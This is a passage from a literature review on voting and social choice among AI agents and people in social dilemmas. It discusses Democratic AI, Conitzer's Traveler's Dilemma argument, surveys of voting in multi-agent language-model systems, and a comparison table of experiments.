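Voters in the tax experiment voted on a game they had not yet played. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people try two rules before voting, and trained an AI system to design a rule that would win as many votes as possible. The AI Economist's planner instead maximised a welfare function that its designers had chosen.

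The experiment used a public goods game with four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. The shared pot of contributions grew by 60%, and a redistribution rule decided how to divide it. With equal shares, each contributed coin returns 0.4 coins to every player, as in the five-agent game, so players gain by free-riding.

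Koster and colleagues developed the rule in four steps:

1. They recorded how people played and voted in the game.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these players, because training with live participants would have taken too long and cost too much.
3. They used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from the simulated players.
4. They tested the rule on new participants, added the new data and repeated the process.

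In the final tests, participants played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for the one they wanted to use again. The competing rules included three standard ones. Strict egalitarianism divides the pot equally. The libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the coins they contribute. Liberal egalitarianism pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute.

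| Rival | Voters | Vote share of the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 63.3% |

The human referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The vote was closest between the AI-designed rule and the liberal egalitarian rule. Under the most unequal endowments, the AI-designed rule received 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from an even split.

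Like its closest rival, the winning rule rewards players for the share of their coins that they contribute, which favours those who start with less. However, it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

Koster and colleagues describe the votes as majority elections, but a rule's share of its group's four votes only set its chance of returning for the last rounds. A rule with three votes had a 75% chance. This is equivalent to following a randomly chosen voter, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. The experiment therefore measures which rule people prefer, but not how they would behave under a rule chosen by a binding majority.

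The libertarian rule ended the dilemma without a vote. Players get back 1.6 coins for each coin they contribute, so even a selfish player gains by contributing, and contributions rose. Rewarding agents according to what they contribute should work for reinforcement learners too, but the sharp penalty for small contributions could be harder for them. A learner that starts near zero and changes its contribution only slightly may get almost nothing back each time, and never discover that it would gain by contributing half.

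The comparison with selfish simulated players is the most relevant to artificial agents. It shows that a rule can fail when the agents it governs differ from those it was trained on. When endowments were unequal, the rule trained on the selfish players paid mainly the three poorer participants. The richer human player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less to share. With equal endowments, the two AI-designed rules were about equally popular.

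Designers of artificial societies have an advantage here because they can train a rule on copies of the actual agents. But those agents may keep learning after the rule takes effect, so the designers would have to retrain the rule as the agents change. Training a rule to win votes is also risky if a minority cannot protect itself. In this game, the richer player could respond to a bad rule by withholding coins. If the environment took the coins automatically, a planner trained only to win votes could favour the three poorer players at the richer player's expense and still win. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger of majority rule and suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective.

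## What has been tested, what has not, and why the literature is small

Few experiments have let artificial agents vote in a social dilemma. The idea dates back to at least 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues listed social choice among the tools for building institutions that help AI agents cooperate.

### What research agendas ask of social choice

Dafoe and colleagues asked whether the classical axioms, such as Arrow's, are the right ones for groups of humans and machines. They also asked whether researchers could combine axioms with methods that learn from data, and whether some ways of characterising voting rules would be particularly useful for supporting cooperation.

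Software voters break assumptions that are reasonable for people. Treating all voters alike is fair among people, but it rewards a program for copying itself. Arrow's theorem also assumes that a voting rule must work for any rankings the voters might submit, but a designer who trains the agents can shape those rankings. For example, if the designer chooses rewards that make preferences single-peaked, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. The power to shape rankings is dangerous in a group that includes people, because whoever trains the agents also decides how they vote.

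Dafoe and colleagues also proposed letting people state what an institution should achieve and having an AI system design it. They thought such designs might work better but be harder to understand, so they asked how much people value democratic procedures for their results and how much for the simplicity of a rule like plurality.

An and Du survey research on learning from data, including neural networks that imitate existing voting rules or learn new ones. In one study they cover, by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, networks predicted a rule's winners accurately but often violated the axioms that define the rule. The survey ends with 18 open problems: six on auctions and similar markets, six on learned voting rules, and six on training AI systems on human preferences. None concerns agents that vote and then decide whether to cooperate. The closest is how to protect a mechanism that learns from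 past bids against bidders who distort their bids to influence its future rules. Those bidders adapt, but they compete for goods and do not face a social dilemma.

Funding shows a similar pattern. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, describes 12 grants in a list last updated in December 2024, and only one description mentions voting. That grant gave $233,264, less than a tenth of the money on the list, to Policy Aggregation, a project by Ariel Procaccia at Harvard. The project infers people's preferences from their behaviour and combines them by voting or Nash welfare, so its voters are people with a stake in an AI system's policy, not agents in a dilemma.

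Some of the other grants support related work. One funds research on leaders that commit to a strategy to make others cooperate, but there is no mention of electing them in its description. Another, for $293,574, covers work on cooperative norms and environments such as GovSim, to which other researchers later added votes. It is unclear from the list whether the foundation turned down proposals on voting or never received any.

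### Conitzer's case for social choice

Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University received $500,000, one of the two largest grants on the list. In a short talk, *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) warned that two agents can each have almost exactly the goals that humanity wants and still produce a terrible outcome.

A version of the Traveler's Dilemma illustrates this. Two agents each pick a number from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1, and humanity receives the lower number. Each agent values the outcome as humanity does, except that it gains 0.2 if its number is the lower one and loses 0.2 if it is the higher. The agents' goals therefore never differ from humanity's by more than 0.2. But if both pick 10, either can do better by switching to 9.9, because the outcome falls by only 0.1 and the agent gains 0.2. The same reasoning applies at every number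 above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0. Conitzer adds that standard reinforcement learners that optimize only their own utility would end up at such an equilibrium.

A binding vote on one number for both agents would solve this problem, since both would vote for 10. Conitzer, however, argues for using social choice theory at an earlier stage, when developers train language models on feedback from people who disagree and someone has to decide whose feedback counts and how to combine it. He argues that the theory is the right framework for this decision and that using it well would make AI systems safer.

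This is a strong argument, because developers who ignore the question still end up using some method of aggregation. But it is about what a system should aim for. In the number game, the agents have nearly perfect aims and still reach the worst possible outcome, so better aggregation of human feedback would not remove the need for rules on how the agents interact.

### Votes among agents with a common goal

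Voting is common among language models, but mostly for purposes other than making learning agents cooperate. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together, in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*. Most either let one agent decide for the group, which the survey calls dictatorial, or used plurality voting, which in the survey includes majority and unanimous decisions. One system maximised a utilitarian score, and the rest had no collective decision or did not specify one.

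Zhao and colleagues built GEDI, a module that widens the choice of decision methods. It can collect full rankings from agents and count them by rules such as the Borda count, instant runoff and Minimax. They tested ten decision methods on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Collective methods generally did better than a single agent, and most voting rules were effective with only three agents. The gains depended heavily on the model, and some models hardly improved under any method.

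A more recent review, *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), covers 141 studies of systems in which language models debate before answering, found in searches up to July 2025. The studies contain 151 designs, 97 of which specify how the group settles on an answer. Of those, 46% use a majority vote, 21% require consensus and 13% have a judge weigh the arguments. The rest use scores, weighted votes or averages. Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted the usual design by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) partly fills this gap by comparing voting and consensus procedures using the same underlying model.

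Motger and colleagues define the agents in a debate as working together on the same task, so even many debate studies add little evidence about social dilemmas.

Their methods could still be useful as controls. One of GEDI's ten methods adopts a randomly chosen agent's ballot, which shows how much the group gains by counting the other ballots. In another, a single agent decides after seeing random ballots that it believes are the group's. Comparing this agent with one that sees the real ballots shows whether their content matters. The fishery experiments with elected leaders and voted norms have no such controls.

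### The experiments side by side

*M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of language models' social behaviour, includes a task that combines several ideas tested elsewhere. Five agents play eight periods. In each period they vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 and on a punishment multiplier of 0, 1 or 2. Each agent then contributes between 0 and 10 and may pay 1 to reduce another agent's payoff by the multiplier. The minimum appears to be advisory, because the benchmark records how often agents comply with it. Even with the highest multiplier, a selfish agent would rather let others pay to punish.

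The following table compares this task with the main experiments in which artificial agents or people have voted. The last column shows whether the experimenters also imposed the same institution without a vote.

| Study | Game | Agents | Subject of the vote | Voting rule | Binding? | Imposed without a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Civilization Game | Q-learners | Whether all stay put | Majority | Yes | No |
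| Zhu and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma, public goods | Reinforcement learners | A joint plan | Unanimity | Yes | No |
| Pitt and Mertzani | Common-pool resource | Mostly fixed behaviour | Weights of competing claims | Modified Borda | Agents can cheat | Partly: fixed weights |
| Dizaji | Taxed economy, no clear dilemma | Deep reinforcement learners | Use of tax revenue | Borda | Yes | Partly: planner decides |
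| Airiau and colleagues | Repeated election, no dilemma | Reinforcement learners | A candidate | Plurality | No later action | No |
| Bürgermeister and colleagues | Committee election, no dilemma | Deep reinforcement learners | A committee | Three approval rules | No later action | No |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Fishery | Prompted language models | A leader | Plurality | No | Partly: fixed leaders |
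| Gupta and colleagues | Fishery | Prompted language models | A written norm | Most votes | No, but agents can punish | No |
| Rehm | Fishery | Prompted language models | Laws as programs | Majority | Yes | Partly: single ruler |
| *CoopEval* | Four dilemmas | Prompted language models | A mediator or contract | Approval | No, agents can decline | No |
| *M3-BENCH* | Contribution game | Language models | Minimum contribution and punishment | Majority | Partly | Not part of the task |
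| Hauser and colleagues | Resource for later groups | People | Amount to take | Median | Yes | No |
| Hilbe and colleagues | Public goods | Students | An authority that punishes | Majority | Yes | No |
| Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman | Prisoner's Dilemma | Students | A fine for defecting | Majority | Yes | Yes |

Only the experiment with students by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman has a "yes" in the last column. In the studies marked "partly", someone other than the voters made the decision, but the resulting rules or leaders could also differ. For example, Rehm's single ruler passed different laws than majorities did. The closest equivalent to the student experiment would be to copy each law one group adopts and impose it on a second group at the same point in the game.

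No experiment in the table compares voting rules in a social dilemma. Bürgermeister and colleagues used three rules, but their agents took no actions after the election. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) also compares rules. It tests whether a language model can find a false ballot that improves its outcome, in an election small enough for a program to check every possible ballot. It does not test whether the winning option leads agents to cooperate.

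The number of runs such a comparison requires may be one reason for this gap. If 75% of groups survive under one rule and 85% under another, an experimenter would need about 250 runs with each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rehm had 40 runs for each condition. An easier first step would be to collect full rankings and count the same ballots under several rules. If the rules nearly always choose the same law, there is little reason to compare them further.

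The table also includes no votes by language models in training. Piche and colleagues trained language models on their own payoffs in social dilemmas, but the models did not vote. Other researchers have trained language models to play social deduction games, where models vote players out and crew members win or lose together. An experiment that combined voting with training on individual payoffs would show whether a model that votes for restraint still does so once training rewards it for its own catch.

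None of these experiments lets people and artificial agents vote together in a social dilemma, although Dafoe and colleagues had asked about such groups. A first experiment could put two people and three language models in one fishery and test whether the people accept a law that only the models supported.

### Why there are so few studies

The literature may be small because research on multi-agent learning has concentrated on other games. Du and colleagues divide work on cooperation into two branches. In team-based learning, all agents receive one reward, so they have no conflicting interests to settle by a vote. In mixed-motive learning, which includes social dilemmas, each agent has its own reward. In a rough keyword search in 2020, Dafoe and colleagues found that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers directed about 10–15% of their citations on multi-agent topics to work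 on games of pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

This explanation is incomplete, because mixed-motive games have since attracted plenty of interest. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, 117 teams made 672 submissions to a 2023 contest on such games, which tested coordination, bargaining and the ability to enforce commitments. Many researchers were therefore willing to work on these problems, but they mostly looked for agents that cooperate well under given rules rather than for ways to let agents choose the rules.

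The assumptions of social choice theory probably matter more. The theory usually takes preferences as fixed and stops once the rule has picked a winner. Even experiments with learning voters have kept this structure. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* describes repeated elections by Airiau and colleagues in which each agent's reward was the winner's rank in its own preference order. The agents' preferences stayed fixed while they learned how to vote.

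In a social dilemma, a learner's preference between two laws depends on how it expects the others to behave under each, and this expectation changes during training. The group also has to carry out the decision. The theory is clear when the environment enforces a uniform contribution and when there is no enforcement. The open questions concern the cases in between, such as when learners rarely affect the result or when a group must choose among several imperfect laws. Answering them requires both a theory of voting and experiments with learning agents, which belong to different fields.

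Other mechanisms can also serve the same purpose as voting. Dafoe and colleagues discuss contracts and delegation as ways for agents to make commitments, but treat voting separately, as part of centralised institutions. A researcher looking for a way to stop free-riding will therefore find contracts and mediators first. Contracts also need no electorate and, with suitable software, may need no central authority.

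Voting still has a role when agents can use contracts, because one refusal can block a contract and agents may need a vote to choose among several. Contracts and voting are worth studying together, but the success of contracts gives researchers less reason to ask what voting adds.

The field is also young. All five experiments with language models in the table date from 2025 or 2026. Before language models could read a new law and act on it, experimenters had to train agents for every rule they wanted to test. The literature may be somewhat larger than it seems, because researchers describe similar experiments as work on leadership, norms or governance, and a search for "voting" or "social choice" can miss them.
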